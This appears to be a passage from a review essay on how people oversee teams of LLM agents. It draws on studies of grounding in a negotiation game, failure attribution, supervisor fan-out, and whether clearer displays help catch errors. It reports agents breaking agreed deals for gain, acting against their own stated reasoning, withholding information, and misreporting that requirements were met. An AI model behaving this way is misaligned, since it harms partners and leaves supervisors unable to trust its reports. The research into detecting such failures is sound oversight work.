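In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) tested whether pairs of agents could ground a joint plan. The agents share a stock of materials. Each has its own budget and private projects, such as one that uses three units of wood and two of stone and earns 50 points. They exchange up to five messages each, then submit their purchases separately. If their combined purchases exceed the supply of any material, neither agent earns anything. A game lasts four rounds.

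The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, and played 720 games. The researchers used only puzzles that every model had solved alone with full information, so arithmetic is unlikely to explain the failures. They also ran a smaller set of games without messages. The table compares the two sets for pairs in which both agents used the same model.

| | Conflicting goals, silent | Conflicting goals, talking | Compatible goals, silent | Compatible goals, talking |
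|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds that stayed within the stock | 21.8% | 69.5% | 61.5% | 91.2% |
| Share of the best possible joint reward | 18.0% | 63.2% | 56.8% | 87.2% |
| Rounds with the best joint result | 7.5% | 33.0% | 39.7% | 70.2% |

The agents clearly benefited from talking to each other, so they were sharing useful information. But even when their goals were fully compatible, they missed the best joint result in about 30% of rounds.

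Knowing the same facts was evidently not enough for the agents to produce a good joint plan that both followed. To test whether pairs failed because they told each other too little, Yao and colleagues ran 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini in which both agents could see all the projects from the start. The pairs overdrew the stock less often (8.1% of rounds, down from 12.3%), but they found the best joint result no more often (50.0%, compared with 52.9%). Broken agreements were almost as common as before. Pairs that had settled on a mediocre split repeated it unchanged 46.7% of the time, up from 23.1%.

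The agents did repair failures they could see. After a round in which they overdrew the stock and earned nothing, they almost never submitted the same purchases again, and they earned something in 83.3% of the following rounds. A mediocre result gives no such signal. The failures that agents leave uncorrected are also the hardest for a supervisor to notice.

### One failure, message by message

In the third round of one game, agent A proposed that each agent take five of the ten stone. Agent B replied that its best project needed only one stone and five wood, so five stone would be wasteful. B suggested taking two stone and eight wood, leaving A eight stone and two wood, and asked whether that would work for A's projects.

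So far this is good grounding. B gave a reason and checked that the plan suited its partner. But B had asked for eight wood for a project that uses five. A human partner might have asked what the other three were for and learned that B could run its project twice with ten.

A didn't ask. It confirmed in its private notes, which B couldn't see, that the totals matched the stock. A accepted the split, repeated its own share and asked B to "confirm and finalize", but submitted its purchase before B confirmed anything. This is the clearest point where a person would probably have waited or asked again. In Traum's model, A had requested an acknowledgement and never received one.

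B then learned that A had already submitted. In its private notes, B worked out its purchase from scratch and found that two runs would earn 18 points instead of 9. It assumed that A had taken "around 5-8 stone as discussed", but didn't consider A's two wood. B noted that ten wood would be excellent "if supply allows it". A person with that doubt would probably have asked "You're taking two wood, right?" or scrolled back to check. B ordered two stone and ten wood. Together they had asked for 12 wood when there were only ten, so both earned nothing. If B had kept to its own proposal, each would have earned 9.

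No human pairs played the game, so these three places for a question are inferred from grounding theory. But the example shows how little the messages can reveal about a failure, since the only warning is the missing confirmation. A supervisor would also see a proposal with a reason, an explicit acceptance and the agreed numbers repeated back. Clark and Schaefer count such repetition among the strongest evidence of understanding.

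Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia" and suggest that the model failed to connect its purchase to its earlier commitment. That may be right, but B's notes mention the discussion, so B may instead have gambled on getting more. In another game, an agent proposed taking six stone and its partner agreed, but the agent then announced that it would take all ten because it would gain more that way. That looks more like a broken promise than a misunderstanding. The researchers leave separating the two to future work. A supervisor needs to know which one happened, because clearer messages could fix a misunderstanding but would do little about an agent that abandons a deal when a better one appears.

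### How often do agents withhold, ignore or fail to ask?

The negotiation game gives agents partly opposed interests, whereas most teams are supposed to share a goal. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted failures in 1,642 records of such teams into 14 types. Four of them concern what agents do with information:

| Type of failure | Share of all failures |
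|---|---|
| An agent's action doesn't match its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| An agent doesn't ask for clarification when it should | 6.8% |
| An agent ignores what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| An agent withholds information that others need | 0.85% |

Failing to ask was more than twice as common as ignoring and withholding combined. However, withholding may be undercounted, because whoever reads the record has to realise that one agent knew something another needed. Unasked questions are hard to spot for the same reason. A supervisor can detect the most common of the four failures, which B's notes may illustrate, only by comparing an agent's reasoning with its actions.

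*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines debates in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Of 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer, 94.9% included a failure to recover from an error and 83.4% included a problem with how the group reached agreement. These percentages aren't comparable with the previous ones because each debate could have several labels. The 94.9% figure is also high partly by definition, since a group that ends up wrong has not recovered.

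Of the 500 successful debates used for comparison, 91.2% also contained at least one error, and faulty reasoning was equally common in both groups, at 35%. The groups differed in what agents did after an error. Agents stuck to a wrong way of framing the question in 60% of the failed debates, compared with 8% of the successful ones, and agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates, compared with 20%. The annotation of the successful debates was blind to the outcome, but the failed ones had been selected for being wrong, which may have exaggerated the difference. Even so, a supervisor who intervenes at every mistake would mostly interrupt teams that were going to correct themselves. Watching whether any agent takes up a correction is probably better.

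Teams of seven agents failed about as often as teams of three, and were more likely to drop a correct answer that only a minority held. Letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

Telling agents to ground has had mixed results. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave some agents instructions based partly on Clark's account of common ground. In a trading game, the instructions raised the share of offers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents accepted from 37% to 67%, and their average wealth from 285 to 305. With GPT-5.5, acceptance rose only from 14% to 18% and wealth didn't change. When the researchers altered how much agents could see of their teammates' progress, the Claude agents with the instructions ended up poorer than those without them (258 versus 335).

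### When every agent is right and the team is wrong

A team can fail even when no agent sends a mistaken message. Heng gave a planner, an executor and a verifier a task with a limit of 20 commands for the whole team. Each agent had good reasons for the commands it ran, but the team exceeded the limit in all five runs, using between 57 and 72 commands.

Showing the agents a live count reduced the typical number of commands to 29, but four of five teams still exceeded the limit of 20. When the software refused the 21st command, every team stopped at 20, and their work scored about as well as before. Giving the executor 14 commands and the verifier 6 also worked. Every agent had access to the count, so a lack of shared information can't explain why teams exceeded the limit, but no agent was responsible for the total.

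In another experiment, agents matched categories across several vocabularies for describing academic conferences, but each agent saw only two of the vocabularies. One agent might match "author" in the first vocabulary to "writer" in the second, and another might match "writer" to "contributor" in the third. If a third agent then matches "contributor" to "author of paper" in the first, the team has merged "author" and "author of paper", which the first vocabulary keeps separate. This kind of conflict remained in 9 of 40 tasks. Checking the vocabularies one pair at a time never caught it, while checking all the matches together caught it in all nine. A single agent that saw all the vocabularies left no conflicts.

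A coordinating agent helps only if it has the information that connects the others' work. The team in the command experiment had a planner and a verifier and still overspent. The results show that a supervisor can read every message, find each one reasonable and still miss the failure. They don't show how often such failures happen in practice, because Heng used one model for both experiments, ran the command task only five times per condition and chose vocabularies known to contain conflicts. When agents share a limit, having the software enforce the total is easier than looking for the problem in their conversation.

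### Which agent, and which step?

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a test built from 184 failures by 127 agent teams. The task is to identify which agent made the decisive error in each failure, and at which step. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, assuming that the later steps adjust accordingly.

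Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or nearly half an hour per failure. They sometimes had to visit the web pages an agent had used to check whether it had missed information or the pages didn't contain it. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

Models did much worse at first. With GPT-4o, the best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and a different method was best for finding the step, at 14.2%. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero.

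Two later studies show what has improved. Chen and colleagues collected 220 new failures with full traces, then hid parts of the traces to measure how much the hidden information mattered. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on Who&When.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
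|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces | 66% | 30% |
| Zheng and colleagues, short logs (about 9 steps) | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Zheng and colleagues, long logs (about 29 steps) | 57–82% | 25–39% |

With the same kind of prompt, none of the much smaller models found the right step in the long logs more than 11% of the time. The recent models' gain over them is therefore considerable, though Zheng and colleagues call it modest. Their percentages suggest that they used only 28 long logs, which makes differences between the recent models unreliable. Newer models may do better still, though finding the step has remained harder than finding the agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper, reports this difference for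 every method it compares.

These tests are also easier than supervision in one respect, because the model is told that the team failed. For many of the results, it is also given the right answer to the task. When Chen and colleagues withheld that answer, step accuracy fell from 30% to 26%.

Part of the difficulty is that a failure may not have a single cause. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under Zhang's definition, the decisive error is the invention. Under Chen's, it is the checker's mistake, because the team could still have recovered until then. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labeled 289 logs disagreed about which step was the decisive error in up to about 60% of cases. In the wood and stone game, one expert might blame B for ordering ten wood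 and another A for not waiting.

In and colleagues conclude that tests with one correct answer make models look worse than they are. When they sampled a model several times, its answers included many of the steps that different experts had chosen. That is useful for debugging, although several guesses will match more experts than one guess. Because the "correct" answers come from people, the studies mostly measure how well experts agree, and nobody can give a simple figure for how accurate people are at this task. In Chen's study, agreement before discussion was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

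Patterns across many failures are easier to find than the cause of a single one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on one widely used team of agents, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, though they were often wrong about individual cases. A supervisor can use this to decide which agent to watch most closely.

### Can agents explain their own part?

Asking the agents what went wrong would be quicker than reading the log, but a model's answer may not reflect all the information it has. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the faulty step in a log from the internal activity of small models as they read it. For one model, the classifier was right 48% of the time on short logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. Some of the gap may be because the classifier had learned from labelled failures and the model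 hadn't.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' accounts of joint decisions with their behavior. The study paired 800 agents, all running on Llama-3.3-70B, an older Meta model, for a task that 764 people had already done. Each partner chose one of nine places to look for food, and places with more food carried a higher risk of predator attack. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices and shared the result. Each partner then divided the credit or blame between the two of them.

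Like people, the agents moved towards their partner's preferences. People moved further when the partners were far apart, but agents did so only slightly. People also responded to their partner's last move, while agents showed no detectable sign of doing so. People who gave their partner's interests more weight were less inclined, in their accounts, to claim credit for successes and avoid blame for failures (a correlation of −0.25). Among agents the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04 once the researchers allowed for how far apart the partners' choices were. The researchers warn against relying on such accounts for oversight.

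An agent's account of who was responsible for a joint decision reveals almost nothing about how it adjusts to its partner, which a supervisor would need to know to predict the next joint decision. The correlation is weak in people too, so a supervisor wouldn't learn much about a person's willingness to compromise from that person's account either. The agents' accounts weren't arbitrary, since agents took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice, much as people did. These results come from one model with assigned attitudes to risk, so other models may differ.

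A supervisor can still use these reports to decide where to look. If B said that A had taken too much wood, the supervisor could compare the agreement with the orders and see that A had agreed to take two wood and ordered two, while B had proposed taking eight and ordered ten.

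## How many agents can one person follow at once?

A supervisor who knows where to look still needs time to look, and the other agents keep working in the meantime. The four chatbots in *finch* took turns in one chat, so nobody had to follow more than one at a time. The first prediction, that more agents take more grounding effort and are harder to predict, should matter most when the agents all work at once. Much of the research on this is about people who operate several robots.

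### Neglect time and interaction time

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposed *fan-out*, an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum (neglect time) and how long the person then needs to deal with it (interaction time).

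fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a coding agent works well for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of its supervisor's time. Each cycle lasts 10 minutes, so the supervisor can serve 10/2 = 5 agents. If the agents' reports are hard to follow and each interaction takes 4 minutes, a cycle lasts 12 minutes and the number falls to 12/4 = 3. The supervisor could serve five agents again if each worked unattended for 16 minutes instead of 8.

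These are averages, and five agents would fill the supervisor's time even if they took turns asking for help. If all five stopped at once, the last would wait 8 minutes. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), which studies robots that learn physical tasks with occasional human help, extrapolates from tests of a single robot that ten would occupy one operator for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. But it notes that such averages don't limit how many alerts arrive together or how long a robot waits.

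Neglect time also depends on the person. An agent that can work alone for an hour frees up very little of its supervisor's time if the supervisor watches it throughout. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first measured neglect time by giving simulated robots random goals and timing how long they ran before getting stuck. People left the robots alone for much less time. They saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, and they set short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones. Olsen and Wood therefore replaced neglect time with activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Fan-out then becomes activity time divided by interaction time.

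### How much of the interaction is grounding?

Olsen and Goodrich divide a person's interaction with a robot into four parts. The last column below, which is not from their work, matches each part to Clark and Brennan's grounding costs.

| Part of the interaction | What the person does | Closest grounding costs |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Decides which robot to deal with next | Start-up, speaker change |
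| Context acquisition | Finds out what situation the robot is in | Reception, understanding |
| Planning | Works out what the robot should do | None |
| Expression | Turns the plan into a command | Formulation, production |

Three of the four parts overlap with grounding. Olsen and Goodrich think context acquisition is probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. In Olsen and Wood's experience, giving commands takes only a small part of the time. Neither pair timed the parts separately, so the share that counts as grounding is unknown. With coding agents, verification, or checking whether the work is correct, would take up a further part of the interaction.

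Most interaction effort happens in the person's head, so the researchers calculate it backwards from fan-out and how long the robots run. Like grounding costs, it can therefore be criticized as circular. Olsen and Wood still found a way to test the idea. If effort depends on the interface, it should stay the same when the robots get smarter and rise when the interface gets worse.

In one experiment, eight people at a time raced to find ten targets in a maze, each using 18 simulated robots. One type of robot stopped at every obstacle, another bounced off, and a third planned a path around nearby obstacles. In one set of races, the display was too small to show the whole maze, so people had to scroll.

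| Robot | Robots kept active, full display | Effort, full display | Robots kept active, small display | Effort, small display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 3.06 | 1.12 | 4.48 |
| Bounces off | 2.94 | 2.77 | 2.47 | 3.47 |
| Plans a way around | 5.11 | 2.88 | 3.97 | 3.63 |

On the full display, people kept more than three times as many of the smartest robots active as the simplest ones, but the effort per robot did not differ significantly. Scrolling raised the effort by 25% to 46% and lowered the number of active robots. Adding scrolling comes close to raising a grounding cost without changing the agents, although it made it harder to give commands as well as to see what was going on.

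Another set of races varied the robots' speed. Slower robots take longer to get stuck, so people could keep more of them going. As the number of active bouncing robots rose from 1.62 to 4.44, the effort per robot rose by about 39%, from 2.53 to 3.51. Olsen and Wood attribute this to the extra monitoring and switching. If that is right, each new robot takes up some of the person's time and also slightly increases the effort each of the others needs, which would fit the first prediction.

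### What people lose track of as the number grows

Total effort doesn't measure how often mistakes happen. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person helped robots reach objects in cluttered scenes, either one robot at a time or four at once. Working in parallel cut the operator time for 20 scenes from at most 100 minutes to at most 25, but the robots succeeded less often. In *From One to Many* (2024), people also found the work harder as the number of active robots rose, particularly in longer sessions.

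*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured output and understanding in the same experiment. Six experienced drone pilots supervised simulated building inspections with 5, 10 and 15 drones, for seven minutes each. The drones flew themselves, while the pilots watched a three-dimensional model of the site through a headset and stepped in when something went wrong. Three times per session, the researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped, why, and how many more would probably stop within the next minute.

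| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Predicting how many drones would soon stop (0 to 1) | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

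Xu and colleagues calculated a fan-out of 10.6, which suggests that one pilot can manage ten drones. This fits an earlier estimate of eight to twelve robots cited in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). Going from five drones to ten nearly doubled the fleet's output, but the pilots' awareness of the drones' status fell by about a quarter. They still understood the mission fairly well but lost track of individual drones. With 15, some pilots stopped trying to improve the routes and only dealt with emergencies.

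The study had only six pilots, so the exact scores are unreliable. Larger fleets also had more GPS failures, so pilots had more to notice, and counting stopped drones is harder among 15 than among five. Output per drone may have dropped partly because there was too little work, since the site had only 532 inspection points and the largest fleet covered about 90% of them. The result is still the most direct support for the second half of the first prediction, because the pilots had to say what would happen next. Drones don't exchange messages that a pilot has to interpret, so the result may not apply directly to agents that do.

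### Developers with several coding agents

Programmers now face a similar problem. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who often ran several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three, and most ran between two and four. They typically started a second agent to fill the time while they waited for the first.

All 14 developers said that keeping track of their agents took effort. One could not remember what they had told an agent by the time they returned to its window. Developers were most likely to overlook an agent when it had stopped with an error or a question. Its silence was ambiguous, like the silence Clark and Brennan described in email. Some developers wrote down each agent's decisions and progress so that they could resume the work later.

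Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that works alongside ordinary coding agents. It plans which tasks can run at the same time, keeps a log for each agent, and shows on a dashboard which agents are working, finished or waiting for an answer. Sixteen other developers each worked on one small project with the tool and another without it. Each project had six tickets (descriptions of a feature to build or change) and a 20-minute limit.

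| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tracking the agents took mental effort (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 (not significant) |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 (not significant) |

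The 16 developers in the study finished tickets 63% faster and found the agents easier to track, but did not feel significantly more in control or better at redirecting them. A study this small could easily miss a modest improvement in either. The ratings also record how developers felt about their interventions, so they don't show how well the interventions worked.

Better monitoring may not explain the extra speed. Developers whose ratings of the planning support improved most also tended to gain most in tickets per minute (a correlation of 0.62), while improvements in monitoring were not significantly correlated with speed. Long and colleagues treat these correlations as exploratory. ParallelPilot's default plan uses three agents, which makes the rise in the number of agents less impressive.

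The experiment doesn't test the first prediction directly, since the tool changed both the number of agents and the effort of following them. The agents also worked separately, each on its own copy of the code, and the tool tried to keep their tasks from overlapping, so there were no messages between agents to follow. According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, an operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when the robots work independently. Effort could grow faster when agents talk to each other, because three agents can form three pairs and five can form ten.

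### Agents write faster than people read

Long and colleagues also compare how fast agents write with how fast people read. They cite speeds of 33.9 to 46.8 tokens per second for coding agents and about 5.3 tokens per second, or 238 words per minute, for an average adult. A token is a piece of text, roughly three quarters of an English word.

The writing speeds come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 4,300 sessions of 43 developers using Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The median speed was 33.9 for Codex and 46.8 for Claude Code, and individual steps varied widely around both medians.

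These figures also overstate how much there is to read, because they cover only the time when the model is generating text. That was 41% of the time the agents spent on a request. For most of the rest, the agents were waiting for tools such as test programs. Over the 2,783 hours the agents spent responding, the 186.9 million tokens in the data average 18.7 tokens per second. Some of those are hidden reasoning that the developer can't read. Reasoning makes up 41% of Codex's reported output, and if the same is true of Claude Code, about 11 readable tokens per second remain.

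| Basis | One agent, tokens per second | Three agents, tokens per second | Three agents compared with reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex while generating | 33.9 | 102 | 19 times |
| Claude Code while generating | 46.8 | 140 | 26 times |
| Average over a whole request | 18.7 | 56 | 11 times |
| The same, without hidden reasoning | 11 | 33 | 6 times |

Even on the lowest estimate, three agents that work for ten minutes produce about an hour of reading. The true figure may be higher, because the conversion to words is based on English prose and much of the output is code. But agents also pause. Half of the requests in Zhu and colleagues' data took 38 seconds or less, after which the agent waited for the developer. A supervisor can catch up during these pauses, but only by leaving agents idle.

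People don't try to read everything as it appears. In *From Tokens to Structure* (2026), participants who watched code appear on a screen said they couldn't process it at high speeds, and some preferred to let it finish first. With three agents, a supervisor has to rely on summaries or read only a few passages. A one-line summary lowers reception costs because it takes almost no time to read. But a supervisor who wants to know how an agent understood a request may still have to open the full record.

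### Keeping agents busy and knowing what they are doing

Fan-out measures how many agents a person can keep working. Oversight quality depends on how accurately that person knows what the agents are doing and whether it is right. A person can have high fan-out and still oversee the agents poorly, because fan-out counts a robot as effective while it appears to make progress. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can move quickly towards its target and still be heading into a dead end. A coding agent that is busily building the wrong feature would also count as working well.

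Capacity can even rise because accuracy has fallen. Supervisors partly choose how long to spend on each agent, and that choice reflects their grounding criterion, the level of understanding they treat as good enough. The earlier example can illustrate this if we assume that each agent makes one mistake per cycle and use invented detection rates.

| | Quick check | Careful check |
|---|---|---|
| Time per agent | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
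| Agents served | 5 | 3 |
| Chance of catching a mistake | 50% | 80% |
| Mistakes missed per cycle | 2.5 | 0.6 |

The supervisor who checks quickly has the higher fan-out but misses about four times as many mistakes.

ParallelPilot may have made agents easier to follow and also led developers to check them less closely. Some developers said that checking each window themselves had helped them remember what the agents were doing, and that they checked less once the dashboard did it for them. One called this "giving up my internal representation". Another became less likely to ask follow-up questions or look closely at the work. Long and colleagues didn't measure how accurately developers judged the code or require them to review it, so it's unclear whether the faster work came with more undetected mistakes or fewer.

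So far, grounding costs appear to be more closely related to how many agents a person can run than to how accurately they monitor them. Making the maze harder to see reduced the number of robots people could run, and a dashboard that made agents easier to track was associated with running more of them. The evidence on accuracy is thinner. The drone pilots knew less about each drone as the fleet grew, but Xu and colleagues varied the number of drones, not how hard each one was to understand. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a clearer display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

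A person can contribute to a team without following every agent, though. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces who noticed and who fixed each error when one person worked with a team of AI agents. Of the agents' errors that somebody corrected, the person detected 12% in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. These figures leave out errors that the whole team missed. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person often spotted results that made no scientific sense, particularly in charts one of the agents had drawn.

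## Does making agents' work easier to understand help people catch errors?

The third prediction was that people catch more errors when agents' work takes less effort to understand. In the most direct test so far, people caught exactly the same number of errors with a clearer display as with the ordinary one, and felt more confident about the wrong answers they accepted. Making work easier to understand does seem to help when anyone who understands the agent's message can see the error in it. But for many errors in agents' work, a supervisor can know exactly what an agent did without knowing whether it was right.

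### Clearer displays of an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Magentic-UI records its plan and actions, with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who knew something about agents.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once: putting a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, listing a website's tuna appetisers, and working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Among the finished attempts, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium answers were wrong.

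In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated one. Three people didn't notice the estimate, so they hadn't understood what the agent did. The other three noticed but still didn't reach the right answer. People also didn't act on warning signs. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Participants found the record long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests. With each kind of summary, people judged two wrong answers and one right one.

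| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification looks best, but each summary came with different tasks, and people spent about a third longer on the specification, so its advantage could come from errors that were easier to catch or from the extra time. People's explanations for their mistakes are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart makes a sensible plan easy to follow, but it can hide a mistake in how the agent carried out a step.

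In the last study, the researchers added the specification to the full record and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table below are calculated from the researchers' published averages.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
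|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose slightly, but only because people rejected fewer right answers. With the ordinary display, people were more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one, so their confidence gave some indication of whether the answer was right. With the new display, that difference disappeared.

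With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a useful improvement in accuracy. The time saving is also uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval includes no effect. The rise in confidence after a missed error is only slightly better supported. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have made the measured difference between the two displays smaller than it would be in everyday use.

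The researchers suspect that the checklist's green ticks made people too confident. They filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. The new display therefore made the agent's claims easier to understand but no more accurate.

### Defects that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied errors that nothing on the screen pointed to. They had 36 people each use a coding agent to write six short Python functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct function, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect. The visible failure made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. The silent defect broke a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned people that the checks covered only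 basic functionality.

People readily identified the visible failures, which is unsurprising because they couldn't move on until the checks passed. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). On these tasks, their confidence that the code met every requirement averaged 4.13 out of 5, and they rated it 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained.

People were almost as confident when they left a defect in place as when they fixed it (4.12 compared with 4.30 in the first round, and 3.94 compared with 4.22 in the second). Their confidence also varied little with how hard a defect was to find. People fixed the hardest one 8% of the time and the easiest 75% of the time, but average confidence for every task was between 3.8 and 4.5.

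One task was to total each member's charges at a gym-like business, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't expose it.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each silent defect:

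| Stage | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects in other ways. Very few skipped checking altogether. When people missed a defect, it was usually because their checks produced no evidence of it. They reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. In five cases, a person produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

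People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Constant activity would have been a misleading sign of careful oversight, because when people fixed the defect they spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps reading or thinking.

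Knowledge of programming helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Between rounds, people saw how their first three functions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they chose more relevant ones and interpreted the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Average confidence barely changed (4.17 to 4.09), even though many had just learned that work they were sure about was wrong.

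### Who caught the errors in a team of agents?

Unlike these two studies, *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* involved a team of agents that a person had to follow. In real experiments on tiny crystals, one scientist gave instructions to a lead agent, which coordinated four specialist agents. The specialists operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next, and produced reports and charts.

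The scientist's detection rates of 12%, 12% and 26% are for the four specialists' errors. The table shows who caught the rest.

| Who caught the specialists' errors | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specialist that made the error | 8 | 14 | 17 |
| Another specialist | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| The lead agent | 12 | 31 | 23 |
| The scientist | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 24 | 64 | 57 |

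In the three experiments, the lead agent made 53, 73 and 64 of the errors that somebody caught, more than the four specialists combined. It caught between 36% and 58% of these itself, while the scientist caught 23%, 5% and 17%. The scientist caught 19%, 9% and 21% of all five agents' errors. The scientist also made 21 errors in all, and the agents caught 19 of them. In one case, the lead noticed that a value the scientist had given was wrong by a factor of ten.

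The rise from 12% to 26% is not good evidence that the scientist learned to supervise. The first figure is three errors out of 24, so one more catch would have raised it by about four percentage points. The same scientist worked at the same instrument in all three experiments, but the goals differed. The first involved a lot of setup, while the third depended more on scientific judgement. In the second, the lead agent had a smaller working memory, which may have changed how many errors it made and who could notice them.

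The totals cover only errors that somebody caught, so we can't tell from them how many the scientist missed. An AI model identified the errors from the team's messages. Two other models agreed with 79% and 84% of its accounts of who made, caught and fixed each error.

One of the scientist's catches is more informative than the percentages. The scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. On a chart that one of the specialists had drawn, the scientist saw that the measurements were still on a grid with points 0.05 mm apart. The specialist responsible for choosing positions then found and corrected the fault in its program. Everyone had understood the instruction and the confirmation, and the setting really was 0.01 mm, but it had no effect.

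### Understanding and verification

Grounding establishes what an agent meant, but it doesn't verify that what the agent said or did is correct. Although the scientist and the lead agent had grounded the new setting, only the chart showed that the program wasn't following it.

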